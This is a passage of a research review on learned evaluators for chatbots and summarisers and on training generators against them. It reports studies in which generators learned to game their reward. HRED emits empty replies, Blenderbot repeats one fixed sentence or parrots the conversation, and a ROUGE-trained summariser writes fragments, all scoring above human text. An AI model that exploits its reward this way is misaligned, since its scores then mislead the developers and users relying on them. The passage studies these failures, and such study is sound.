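Such a system could not run exactly this search in a live conversation, because *a* depends on the reference reply and a new message has none. But recorded conversations have references, and developers would use those to train a chatbot on ADEM's scores.

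The gain in score, 1.18 points, is about what picking the highest of many scores would produce. If 470,000 scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.34, the highest would be about 4.7 standard deviations, or 1.6 points, above the average. This comparison is rough, since the 0.34 comes from other tweets and mixes many conversations, but it gives no sign that ADEM made a few enormous errors on these tweets. The search had so many replies to choose from that it could succeed with moderate errors. The store also contained none of the broken text that a generator can produce.

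On ML Retrospectives, Ryan Lowe called the 2019 paper "great" and agreed that ADEM was not very robust to relatively small changes in the data.

### Why ADEM's scores bunched together

Sai and colleagues blamed the narrow spread of ADEM's scores on its equation, which multiplies the reply's vector by vectors for the conversation and the reference. They argued that systems that multiply vectors this way push all the replies' vectors into a narrow cone, making them similar enough to get similar scores.

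They took the idea from Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. A knowledge graph is a database of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", and researchers train models that represent each item in it as a vector. Chandrahas and colleagues found sharp differences in geometry between the vectors that different classes of these models learn. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors:

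conicity = (1/N) × Σ cos(vᵢ, v̄)

A conicity near 1 means that the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, as *Rotate2Think* (2026) explains. Sai and colleagues measured a conicity of 0.59 in ADEM's vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies and described this as a very low spread.

The measurement may be right, but it does not support their explanation. Chandrahas and colleagues studied models that learn their vectors and scores together, so the form of the score can shape the vectors. Lowe and colleagues kept ADEM's encoder fixed while fitting its scoring equation, so the equation could not have changed the vectors. If the vectors formed a cone, the cause lies in the encoder's earlier training.

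Replies whose vectors lie in a narrow cone do not have to receive similar scores. The two replies in the example above, (0.6, 0.9) and (3, 1), scored 1.8 and 5.5. Adding 10 to every number gives (10.6, 10.9) and (13, 11), which raises their conicity from 0.93 to 0.999, so they point in almost the same direction. Their scores become 26.8 and 30.5, but the gap is still 3.7. Setting α to 25 restores the original scores.

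Sai and colleagues also gave an algebraic argument. They considered two replies a distance d apart, with scores s₁ and s₂, and a third reply a small step Δ from the first towards the second. Leaving out a constant that their last line subtracts twice, the third reply's score differs from the first by

Δ × (s₂ − s₁) / d

They reasoned that training could make this difference large by moving the replies closer together, shrinking d towards zero. But the score is linear, so s₂ − s₁ shrinks in proportion to d. Halving d also halves s₂ − s₁ and leaves the ratio unchanged, so moving the replies closer together would not help, even if training could do this.

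High conicity isn't necessarily a sign of a poor model either. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), describing the same work, notes that high conicity seemed to go with better performance among multiplicative models.

A simpler explanation is that minimising squared error favours middling predictions, which Lowe and colleagues had themselves given as the reason ADEM avoided extreme scores. Suppose half of all replies deserve a 5 and half a 1, and the model can detect only one useful feature, which appears in 70 per cent of the good replies and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 when the feature is present and 2.2 when it is absent. The ratings have a standard deviation of 2, but the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.8. The correlation between them is 0.4, which equals the ratio of the two standard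 deviations.

The same relation holds for any linear model with a free constant, fitted by squared error and tested on similar data:

spread of predictions = correlation × spread of ratings

A model that predicts poorly should therefore give scores in a narrow band. This shrinkage minimises its errors, given how little it knows.

Lowe and colleagues did not report the spread of their human ratings. If the ratings fell evenly on the five values from 1 to 5, their standard deviation would be 1.41, and ADEM's correlation of 0.436 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.62 for its scores. The observed 0.34 is little more than half that. The fitting also penalised large weights, which shrinks the predictions further and could explain part of the gap. The gap could also arise because the replies that Sai and colleagues tested were all good, so their scores should vary less than those of a mixed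 set. Nobody has checked how much each contributed.

The fitting certainly set the scale of the scores. Doubling every weight in M and N, and adjusting α to match, would double the gap between any two replies to the same message. The fitting procedure did not do this because larger gaps would have increased the squared error. A developer could also stretch the scores afterwards without changing the order of the replies. The bunching of the scores is therefore a less serious fault than it seems. The harmful results are those where ADEM put replies in the wrong order, as it did with the repeated conversations, the stock phrase and the tweets from the search.

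A fairer version of the argument about cones is that if the encoder gives nearly the same numbers to very different replies, no linear formula can separate them reliably, so the model will predict poorly and shrink its scores. One could test this by keeping ADEM's encoder and fitting a non-linear scorer to the same ratings, which Sai and colleagues did not do.

### Wrong replies that borrow the conversation's words

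By 2020, the available evaluators were non-linear and far larger. That year, Sai and colleagues tested several of them, including their own BERT-based evaluator, DEB (Dialog Evaluation using BERT), on the wrong replies they had crafted for the DailyDialog++ dataset.

DailyDialog++ extends a collection of human-written conversations about everyday subjects such as school, travel and work. For 19,071 conversations or parts of conversations, annotators added five acceptable replies to the original. For 11,429 of these, they also wrote five wrong replies that borrow words from the conversation or use closely related ones, such as "flexibility" or "injuries" when the subject is acrobatics. Two other annotators checked each wrong reply and removed or rewrote any that could pass as acceptable, and another person made a final check.

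An evaluator must accept good replies and reject an equal number of wrong ones, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Sai and colleagues compared the crafted replies with random ones from other conversations. People judged 5 per cent of a sample of 500 random replies to be acceptable after all.

DEB starts from BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and is trained in two further stages to tell whether a reply belongs to a conversation. In both stages, all the wrong replies were chosen at random. Sai and colleagues measured DEB's accuracy after each stage.

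| Training so far | Accuracy with random wrong replies | Accuracy with crafted wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Plus 727 million pairs from Reddit | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Plus DailyDialog++ with random wrong replies | 88.3% | 66.8% |

(The Reddit figure includes 73 million pairs set aside for testing.) The extra conversations raised accuracy by 11.5 points on random replies and by 1.7 on crafted ones, probably because training on more random replies mainly improves an evaluator's ability to recognize off-topic replies, which helps little with crafted replies that share the topic.

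After all its training, DEB accepted 87.9 per cent of the good replies. Its overall accuracy implies that it also accepted about 11 per cent of the random wrong replies and 54 per cent of the wrong replies that people had written to fool it.

Sai and colleagues ran other evaluators on the same test, after training them on DailyDialog++ with random wrong replies.

| Evaluator | Random wrong replies | Crafted wrong replies | Drop |
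|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor (compares the reply with a reference) | 73.4% | 67.6% | 5.8 |
| BERT+DNN (BERT vectors with a small added network) | 74.7% | 60.1% | 14.5 |
| RUBER, reference-free half | 78.2% | 65.0% | 13.2 |
| RUBER-Large, a bigger version | 82.4% | 68.9% | 13.4 |
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% | 21.5 |

DEB was easily the best at rejecting random replies, but RUBER-Large did slightly better on the crafted ones. The BERT regressor, the only evaluator in the table that does not read the conversation, had the smallest drop. This fits the annotators' method of borrowing words from the conversation, which should not mislead an evaluator that never sees it. But the regressor needs a reference and was the weakest of the five on random replies, so its small drop does not show that evaluators should ignore the conversation.

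Sai and colleagues also retrained ADEM for this task, with a target of 5 for good replies and 1 for random ones. It reached only 64.7 per cent on random replies, and its scores still clustered in the middle. The clustering could come from ADEM's linear formula or from its low accuracy, and this test cannot separate the two because the retrained model kept both.

### What the larger evaluators did with altered replies

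The 2020 study repeated several of the earlier alterations on the newer evaluators. The figures below show the share of good replies that each evaluator still accepted after the change.

| Alteration | DEB | RUBER-Large | BERT+DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 81.7% | 93.5% |
| Word order reversed | 60.0% | 70.3% | 80.4% |
| Words jumbled | 69.3% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Only nouns kept | 60.1% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
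| Punctuation removed | 86.4% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Common words removed | 85.8% | 73.6% | 29.3% |
| Synonyms | 81.2% | 70.8% | 91.1% |

DEB clearly improved on ADEM in one way, because it almost ignored missing punctuation and reacted much more to reversed sentences, as a person would. But it still accepted 60 per cent of the reversed replies. Like RUBER, it had learned from wrong replies that people wrote, so little in its training taught it to penalise bad word order.

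BERT+DNN rejected every list of nouns but accepted most reversed replies, the worst result of the three evaluators on word order. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of it. Sai and colleagues suggested that it misses word order because it keeps only the largest value at each position across all the words' vectors.

BERT+DNN told real replies from random ones with 75 per cent accuracy, but its scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of replies written by chatbots. Sai and colleagues generated replies to 100 conversations with each of five dialogue systems and had five people rate every reply from 0 to 3. The Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.016 for BERT+DNN, 0.111 for RUBER, 0.265 for RUBER-Large and 0.440 for DEB. Across these four evaluators, higher accuracy on random replies did go with higher correlation.

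### Training on the crafted replies

Adding 500 crafted replies, from 100 conversations, to DEB's training data raised the share of crafted replies it correctly rejected from 45.6 to 70.85 per cent. When its training included all the crafted and random replies in the training set, its accuracy reached 92.7 per cent on new crafted replies and stayed at 88.7 per cent on random ones.

Training on crafted replies alone worked less well. After this training, RUBER-Large reached 90.5 per cent on crafted replies but fell from 82.4 to 64.0 per cent on random ones, even though wrong replies of the random kind should have been easier to reject.

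DEB was better at rejecting the replies written to fool it than at rejecting random ones, which is suspicious. It may have learned something about how the annotators wrote. Their crafted replies averaged 13.8 words and the acceptable replies 10.1, so length alone gives a hint. The annotators were also told to reuse words from the conversation, which could have left a recognisable style. The test replies came from the same annotators following the same instructions, so the 92.7 per cent result does not show whether DEB became better at judging relevance or only learned that style. A fairer test would use new wrong replies from other people who knew what the retrained evaluator could do. Sai and colleagues described the gain as expected and warned that collecting crafted replies is not always feasible.

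Khalid and Lee later wrote rules that alter replies automatically, such as by contradicting something said earlier, swapping names or repeating words. They had newer evaluators score the altered replies and counted an error whenever a score failed to move as it should, usually downwards. One evaluator, DialogRPT, had learned from votes and replies on Reddit. Its training included telling real replies from random ones, and it made errors in only 13 per cent of cases when a random reply replaced the real one in Reddit conversations. When the rules repeated words from the reply, its error rate across three datasets was 86 to 91 per cent, though in many of these errors the two scores were nearly equal. When the rules put a speaker's previous answer in front of the new reply, the rate was 89 to 98 per cent.

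Another evaluator, which used the language model GPT-2 to judge coherence, had the opposite weaknesses. It made errors on at most 5 per cent of the repetitions, but on 78 to 90 per cent of replies that the rules had made dull, for example by substituting "I don't have a good answer to that." Each figure rests on about 100 altered conversations, and a manual check found that the rules had worked as intended only 84 per cent of the time. Small differences therefore mean little, but the contrast between the two evaluators is far too large to be explained by these limitations, so a developer who had fixed the faults found in one would have learned almost nothing about the other.

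Researchers have since used both kinds of test on large language models. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) reused Khalid and Lee's altered replies, and *DRE* (2025) had a language model, instead of human annotators, follow the DailyDialog++ instructions for writing wrong replies. *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) compared evaluators on crafted wrong replies. It found that, among existing methods, those based on large language models agreed best with human judgements, and DEB was among the stronger of the rest. The paper's own method, which gives a language model extra information about the structure of each sentence's meaning, did better still.

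## Training dialogue systems against learned evaluators

Sai and colleagues searched for replies that ADEM overrated, but only among sentences that people had already tweeted. A generator in training can produce any string of words that raises its reward. Researchers began training chatbots against learned evaluators at about the time ADEM appeared. Some used evaluators fitted to human ratings, and others used classifiers that needed no ratings.

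### Telling human replies from machine replies

The classifiers learn to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones. Their training data is very easy to collect, since a generator can produce unlimited machine replies and recorded conversations provide the human ones. A generator writes like a person, in a narrow sense, if the classifier classifies its replies as human.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) studied Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting short answers to emails. They left the generator unchanged and trained a second network to distinguish its replies from human ones, using emails paired with equal numbers of each. The network classified 62.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50.

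In a test of what it had learned, the classifier scored and ranked 100 of the generator's replies to each of 100 donated emails. Longer replies tended to rank higher, even when incoherent. Among replies of the same length, those with less common wording ranked higher, such as "Ya" over "Yes", and "Thank you" was never among the top few. Both patterns correspond to known faults of the generator, whose replies were too short and relied on stock phrases.

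A classifier trained to tell a generator's replies from people's learns whatever separates the two, and length is an easy clue. If the generator were then trained against this classifier while the classifier stayed fixed, it could probably raise its score by writing long, rambling replies. ADEM, by contrast, favoured short replies.

Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that people would prefer a generator that fooled the classifier more often. They also considered using one evaluator fitted to human ratings, like ADEM, to score every new system. They expected such an evaluator to do badly on systems missing from its training data, and warned that researchers "may naturally find its weaknesses". They suggested that each research group contribute a classifier trained against its own system, so that a new system would be tested against many of them.

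### Updating the classifier along with the generator

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, used the classifier's output as a reward. Their generator had already learned to predict replies from film subtitles. Training then repeated the following loop:

1. The generator writes replies to real messages. The classifier trains on these as machine examples and on the real replies as human examples. This step runs five times.
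2. The generator writes a new reply, and the classifier outputs the probability that a person wrote it.
3. A policy gradient step uses that probability as the reward.
4. The generator takes an ordinary training step on the real reply.

Unlike a fixed evaluator, the classifier in adversarial training is retrained on the generator's latest outputs. If the generator starts to overuse a phrase that fools the classifier, that phrase soon becomes common in the machine-written examples, and the classifier can learn to reject it.

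Without the fourth step, ordinary training on real replies, the process became unstable after a few hours and the generator quickly got worse at predicting real text. Li and colleagues explained that if the generator's replies get worse for a while, the classifier learns to recognise all of them, and every reply gets a low reward. These rewards indicate that the replies are bad but not what a good one looks like, and the generator has almost no chance of producing one by random sampling. Training on real replies keeps supplying good examples.

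If someone asks "what's your name" and the generator answers "I don't know", the basic method makes all three words less probable, although "I" would also begin a good answer. A variant named REGS, for "reward for every generation step", scores each partial reply separately. Its more accurate form completes each partial reply five times at random and averages the classifier's scores for the results, so a 20-word reply needs 100 complete samples.

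Even with these measures, the generator could still collapse, according to a separate group, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*. They pointed out that nothing in the 2017 method constrains the policy directly, so it could settle on generic replies or even give the same ungrammatical sentence to every message. Their remedy was to add an entropy bonus, which changes the reward for each word to

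reward − λ × log(probability of the word)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. A word that the policy chooses with probability 0.01 earns a bonus of 4.6λ, while a word that it always chooses earns nothing. Always giving the same reply therefore forfeits the bonus. Their full method also replaced the classifier with a network that scores each word, and they reported better overall results than existing systems.

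### Was the fooled classifier any good?

Li and colleagues also used a classifier to measure the finished systems. They trained it separately from the one that supplied the reward, and defined

adversarial success = 1 − accuracy of the classifier

If a system's replies were indistinguishable from human ones, the classifier would be right half the time and adversarial success would be 0.5. But a classifier that guesses at random also gives 0.5, however bad the replies are, so a high figure can mean either a good generator or a poor classifier.

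To separate the two, Li and colleagues tested the classifier on four cases with a known right answer. Sai and colleagues later adapted this idea for ADEM.

| Replies labelled "human" | Replies labelled "machine" | Correct adversarial success |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Also human | 0.5 |
| Machine | Also machine | 0.5 |
| Human | Random utterances | 0 |
| Human | The utterance that came after the real reply | 0 |

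The evaluator reliability error (ERE) is the average distance between the classifier's result and the correct one over the four cases. A perfect classifier has an error of 0. A classifier that guesses at random gets the first two cases right and misses each of the other two by 0.5, so its error is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25.

By that standard, the reported figures are poor. A simple classifier based on single words had an error of 0.232, the hierarchical neural network that Li and colleagues used for their main results had 0.193, and their best model, which combined neural and hand-designed features, had 0.152. The first two cases contain nothing to learn, so any classifier should have an accuracy near 0.5 on new data. If the hierarchical network did, nearly all its error came from the last two cases, where its accuracy in telling a real reply from a human sentence in the wrong place must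 have averaged only about 61 per cent.

The same network had no trouble recognising machine replies.

| How the system produced its replies | Adversarial success | Accuracy at telling its replies from random human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most probable reply | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Most probable word at each step | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Mutual information reranking | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Words drawn at random by probability | 0.372 | 0.679 |
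| Adversarial training, basic reward | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, REGS | 0.098 | 0.952 |

(Mutual information reranking takes a list of candidate replies and prefers those from which a second model could guess the original message, which works against stock phrases.)

The ordinary generator with its words drawn at random, which needs no special training, would rank first if adversarial success were the only measure. But Li and colleagues found that its replies were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical. For example, it answered a remark about testing Sammy's response to conditioning with "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects".

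The right-hand column, added to catch this, gives a classifier's accuracy at telling a system's replies from randomly picked human utterances. The low figure for random drawing suggests that this system got its high success by being unpredictable. The check catches only unpredictability. A system that answered "I don't know" to everything would get an excellent figure, because its replies would be very easy to tell from random human utterances.

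Adversarial success was 0.098 with adversarial training, roughly double the 0.049 achieved by taking the most probable word each time. Li and colleagues noted that some gain was to be expected because they had trained the system on an objective close to this measure. The classifier still identified about 90 per cent of the system's replies as machine-generated.

The human judgements are better evidence. Three judges compared the adversarially trained system with mutual information reranking on 200 messages. They preferred the adversarial system's reply 62 per cent of the time and the reranking system's 18 per cent, with the rest tied. For three-turn conversations in which each system talked to itself, the figures were 72 and 10 per cent. Training against a learned evaluator therefore produced a chatbot that people liked better than a strong alternative. It is harder to say how much of this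 came from the reward, because the judges did not compare the system with the same generator before adversarial training. Li and colleagues also did not try a fixed classifier, so updating it plausibly helps, but this is untested.

### Choosing replies for Alexa users

An evaluator can also guide a chatbot that selects replies instead of writing them. In 2017, Iulian Serban and colleagues at MILA, a research institute in Montreal, entered the Alexa Prize, a competition to build chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes their system, in which many models proposed replies and a learned scorer chose among them. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), which uses the same crowd ratings as the earlier paper, counts 22 of these models. They included Alicebot, which fills in templates, Evibot, which answers factual questions, and models that retrieved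 comments from Reddit and newspaper sites.

Crowd workers read excerpts from real Alexa conversations and rated four candidate replies to each from 1 to 5. They produced 199,678 ratings, of which 137,549 were used to train the scorer, nearly fifty times as many as ADEM had. The scorer was a neural network that took 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate reply, and output a probability for each of the five ratings.

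Serban and colleagues found that workers often gave high ratings to generic replies, as Lowe and colleagues had warned. Before training the scorer, Serban's team lowered every 5 to a 4 for four models that mostly produced such replies. They also subtracted a point from any reply made up only of very common words.

The scorer's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 with new ratings, close to ADEM's 0.436 on different data. This was enough to help choose among candidate replies. The replies it ranked first had an average crowd rating of 2.63, compared with 2.25 for a hand-written rule that used Evibot's reply when there was one and Alicebot's otherwise. About 46 per cent of the scorer's choices were still poor or very poor.

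The team also wanted a reward closer to what users thought of a whole conversation. Alexa users could score a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended, and the team had 4,340 scored conversations. They fitted a linear model to predict the final score from 23 features of a single turn, including the scorer's output, the length of the reply and signs that the user was confused. The model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.19 with real user scores, and their mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for predicting the average score every time. Serban and colleagues blamed the small dataset and noisy user scores, which could depend on a single misheard sentence or on the user's mood.

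They then tried several ways of training the policy that chose replies. The most elaborate, Q-learning AMT, practised in simulated conversations:

1. The simulator keeps a coarse description of the conversation, consisting of the type of the user's last remark, its sentiment, and whether it was generic. There are 60 possible combinations.
2. It draws a recorded conversation that fits the description.
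3. The policy chooses a reply.
4. The crowd-trained scorer supplies the reward, from −2 for a very poor reply to 2 for an excellent one.
5. Another model predicts the next description, and the process repeats.

In summer 2017, the team randomly assigned Alexa users to six policies. About 200 people who had not rated the chatbot before scored each policy.

| Policy | What it learned from | Average crowd rating of its choices | Average score from Alexa users |
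|---|---|---|---|
| Evibot, otherwise Alicebot | Nothing (fixed rule) | 2.25 | 2.86 |
| Supervised AMT | Crowd ratings | 2.63 | 2.80 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | Crowd ratings, then predicted user scores | – | 2.74 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | Crowd ratings, then real user scores | 2.61 | 2.86 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | Crowd ratings, then predicted user scores | – | 2.84 |
| Q-learning AMT | Crowd ratings, then simulated conversations | 2.64 | 3.15 |

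The policy that picked the reply the scorer rated highest did clearly better than the fixed rule according to crowd workers, but no better according to users. The margin of error on the difference in user scores is about 0.3, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain. The two groups also judged different things, as crowd workers rated single written replies and users scored entire spoken conversations.

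Q-learning AMT had the best user score in the first test. Serban and colleagues reported that it was significantly higher than every other policy's, and attributed this to a more adventurous strategy that chose facts and newspaper comments where other policies fell back on Alicebot. In the second test, Q-learning AMT scored 2.92 and off-policy REINFORCE 3.06. In the third, they scored 3.06 and 3.03, and neither test showed a significant difference. The average difference between the two policies across all three tests, weighted by precision, was within 0.02 of zero, with a margin of error of about 0.13. The team suggested that the users had changed between tests, with fewer children once school began, but chance would explain the results equally well.

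These experiments put little pressure on the evaluator. In the simulator, Q-learning AMT earned an average reward of −0.15 per turn, the same as the policy that always picked the reply the evaluator scored highest. Reinforcement learning had not raised the score, so a higher score does not explain what users liked about Q-learning AMT in the first test. Both policies also had to choose from replies that other models proposed. If the evaluator overrated some absurd string of words, a policy could exploit that only if one of those models produced the string.

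Serban and colleagues also cite an earlier system of this type, which Zhou Yu and others built in 2016. It learned a reward from crowd ratings and used it to train a policy in simulated conversations with a template-based chatbot. That policy also chose among response strategies, and its replies became more appropriate with training.

### An ADEM-style evaluator as a reward

No published study appears to have trained a generator on ADEM's scores, although ADEM's trained weights are public. The closest study is *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement* (Deriu and Cieliebak, 2019). Its evaluator, AutoJudge, used the same kind of VHRED encoder as ADEM and the same formula without the reference term.

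AutoJudge was trained on crowd ratings from a set of 5,000 turns, produced by five dialogue systems talking to themselves, starting from 100 Twitter conversations. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.573 with the crowd ratings on new conversations. When one system was left out of training and its dialogues were used for testing, the average correlation was 0.544, far above ADEM's 0.130 in a similar test. Some of this correlation may come from conversations getting worse as they go on. In three dialogues that the paper prints in part, the ratings start near 5 and mostly end at 1, so an evaluator could do well by detecting how much a conversation had already deteriorated.

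Deriu and Cieliebak first used AutoJudge to choose among the five systems' replies at each turn. People rated the resulting conversations 3.47 on average, far above the five systems' average of 2.74 but only slightly above the best single system's 3.31. With 100 conversations per system and no reported margin of error, the lead over the best system could be chance.

HRED, one of the five systems, was then trained by policy gradient with AutoJudge as the reward. The total reward per conversation rose from 21.74 to 37.41, but by then every reply was empty, because HRED had learned to output the end-of-reply marker before any words. If the total covers ten turns, as in the rated conversations, AutoJudge gave each empty reply an average of about 3.7 out of 5.

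The encoder turns even an empty reply into a list of numbers, which the formula scores like any other. Deriu and Cieliebak thought the main problem was that the rated conversations contained no empty replies, repeated replies or single replies used for everything. When they added artificial bad examples to AutoJudge's training data, its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.50, and the reinforcement learning went no better. Larger batches and a less noisy training method did not help either, so random variation in the updates was probably not the cause.

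Both experiments used the same evaluator, AutoJudge. It was safe, and perhaps useful, for choosing among five replies from systems like those in its training data, but it failed completely when a generator could write anything. Its correlation of 0.573 did not indicate that it would fail in the second case.

### Turning Blenderbot against newer evaluators

Deriu and Cieliebak later turned this failure into a test. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, trained a chatbot to maximise an evaluator's score and then looked at what it wrote. The chatbot was Blenderbot, a much stronger generator than HRED. They used six reference-free scores:

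- USR Ret, which comes from a model trained to retrieve suitable replies
- USR MLM, which measures how predictable a language model finds the words of a reply
- USR Full, which combines the other two USR scores
- ATT, a human-or-machine classifier that its developers trained adversarially
- MAUDE, an evaluator for use during live conversations
- the probability that Blenderbot's own language model assigns to a reply

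For each score, they trained Blenderbot on conversations from DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat (in which speakers play assigned characters). Each run had 7,500 updates. They repeated every run ten times and kept the one with the highest reward.

Blenderbot learned one of three degenerate strategies in all 18 combinations. In 13, it gave the same response regardless of the conversation. When trained on MAUDE with DailyDialog, it always replied, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" MAUDE scored this 0.99 out of 1 as a reply to someone who had just mentioned a business meeting. In three combinations, Blenderbot parroted parts of the conversation, sometimes with small changes such as turning "you" into "I". In the other two, it inserted words from the conversation into a template such as "i'm not sure if i'd like to …".

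The label "fixed" fits some of the 13 cases only loosely. In eight of them, a single sentence made up at least 70 per cent of the replies. The other five were less uniform, and the researchers classified them by hand. With the language-model score on PersonaChat, the most common reply made up only 1 per cent of the output.

The table gives the PersonaChat results. The last column shows the score when the strategy that training found is applied to every test conversation.

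| Evaluator | Spearman correlation with people | Human replies | Blenderbot before training | Conversation copied | Strategy found by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.605 | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.925 | 0.977 (fixed) |
| USR MLM | 0.303 | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.794 | 0.852 (fixed) |
| USR Full | 0.585 | 7.512 | 6.797 | 8.933 | 7.542 (parrot) |
| ATT | −0.099 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.813 (fixed) |
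| MAUDE | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.844 | 0.898 | 0.933 (fixed) |
| Blenderbot's language model | 0.266 | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.223 | 0.250 (fixed) |

ATT's result looks the most dramatic, with an average score of 0.0024 for human replies and 0.813 for a jumble of exclamation marks, digits and swear words. But an ordinary correlation study had already found a slightly negative relation between ATT's scores and human ratings on this dataset, which made it unsuitable for use there. On Empathetic Dialogues, where its correlation with human ratings was higher, at 0.385, neither people nor any ordinary system averaged above 0.120, while the fixed response scored 0.731.

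USR Ret is a more worrying case. Of the six evaluators, it had the highest correlation with human ratings on PersonaChat, higher than AutoJudge or ADEM had on their own data. Yet it scored one rambling sentence about loving music, used as the reply in every conversation, above the replies that people had written.

On MAUDE, the trained policy's replies averaged 0.98, above the human average of 0.951. About 70 per cent of them were exactly the fixed response, which scored 0.933 when used alone.

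Training did not always find the biggest weakness either. An exact copy of the conversation scored 8.933 on USR Full, well above the 7.542 for the parrot strategy that Blenderbot had learned. Copying also scored higher than human replies on USR MLM and the language-model score. Both metrics depend on how predictable the words are, and words that have just appeared in the conversation are easy to predict.

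Across the three datasets, the extracted strategies scored above human replies in 15 of the 18 cases. The human figures for DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues may contain a copying error, because they match those of one of the chatbots to the last digit on five of the six scores. The PersonaChat figures do not have this problem.

Deriu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the degenerate replies, so how far quality fell is unknown. The jumble of swear words hardly needs a rating, but a question such as "What do you like to do in your free time?" would suit some conversations well enough. Still, a chatbot that says the same thing to everyone is plainly worse than the original Blenderbot, whose replies on PersonaChat people had rated 1.507 on a scale from 0 to 2.

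Because only the highest-reward run of ten was kept, the results show that training can find these strategies, but not how bad a typical run would be. According to the appendix, runs almost always ended in one of the three strategies, but no count is given. A developer who trusted the evaluator would also keep the run with the highest reward, so the selection is realistic in that respect.

A larger limitation is that the paper describes no penalty for drifting from the original Blenderbot, a safeguard that later work on reward models commonly adds. Deriu and colleagues also used no ordinary training on human replies, which Li and colleagues had found necessary, and they kept the evaluators fixed throughout. In one plotted run, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 while the share of identical replies rose from zero to 94 per cent. A drift penalty would have reduced the reward for that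 collapse, but Deriu and colleagues did not test whether it would have led to better replies or only delayed the same ones.

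## Training summarisers and translators against learned rewards

Blenderbot collapsed into stock phrases when it could write anything and its only reward came from a fixed evaluator. Summarisers can degenerate similarly, even when the reward compares every output with a human-written reference. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) found this with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric rather than a learned evaluator.

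They first gave their neural network ordinary training on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail stories with human-written summaries. At each step of the reinforcement learning that followed, the network wrote two summaries, one by sampling each word from its own probabilities and the other by always taking the most probable word. The second summary's ROUGE-L score served as the baseline, so the sampled summary became more probable only if it scored higher than what the network would normally write.

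Paulus and colleagues also trained a mixed version, with

loss = γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × ordinary loss

where the ordinary loss falls as the network gives higher probability to the words of the human summary. They set γ to 0.9984, but the two losses differ greatly in size, so ordinary training had more influence than that number suggests. Five crowd workers then rated each version's summaries of 100 stories from 1 to 10.

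| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE scores was the worst on both human ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary version's summary of the same story. Fragments can still match words in the reference, and ROUGE does not penalise unfinished sentences. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, nearly every summary ran to the maximum length and many stopped mid-sentence.

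People rated the mixed version highest, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that chatbots in adversarial training also needed ordinary training on human replies. But the mixed version beat ordinary training by only about 0.3 points, and Paulus and colleagues gave no margins of error.

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, kept ROUGE as a reward and added two learned classifiers. One gave more weight to words and phrases it classified as important, and the other rewarded summaries that follow logically from the reference. On 100 samples, people found the resulting summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an established neural summariser. But this human evaluation did not include summaries from the same network trained on ROUGE alone, so it isn't clear how much the classifiers contributed.

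### Learning a reward from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, replaced ROUGE with a reference-free evaluator fitted to human ratings. The ratings came from Chaganty and colleagues and covered 500 news articles with five summaries each. These were the human reference and the outputs of four neural systems, including the ordinary and mixed versions by Paulus and colleagues. The ROUGE-only version was not included, so the evaluator was not trained on that version's fragments.

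Five workers had rated each summary, and Böhm and colleagues used the average rating of overall quality, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tried two ways of fitting the reward R. Regression minimises the squared error:

regression loss = average of (R − human rating)²

Preference learning uses only which of two summaries of the same article people rated higher. It turns the two rewards into a probability,

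P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

and minimises

preference loss = −average of log P(higher-rated summary beats the other)

If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2, then P(A beats B) is 0.73. The loss for this pair is 0.31 if people rated A higher and 1.31 if they rated B higher. Each article's five summaries make ten pairs, so the 500 articles give 5,000 pairs, minus any ties.

The preference loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same article, so adding 10 to all of those rewards doesn't change the loss. It also doesn't account for how far apart the human ratings were, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

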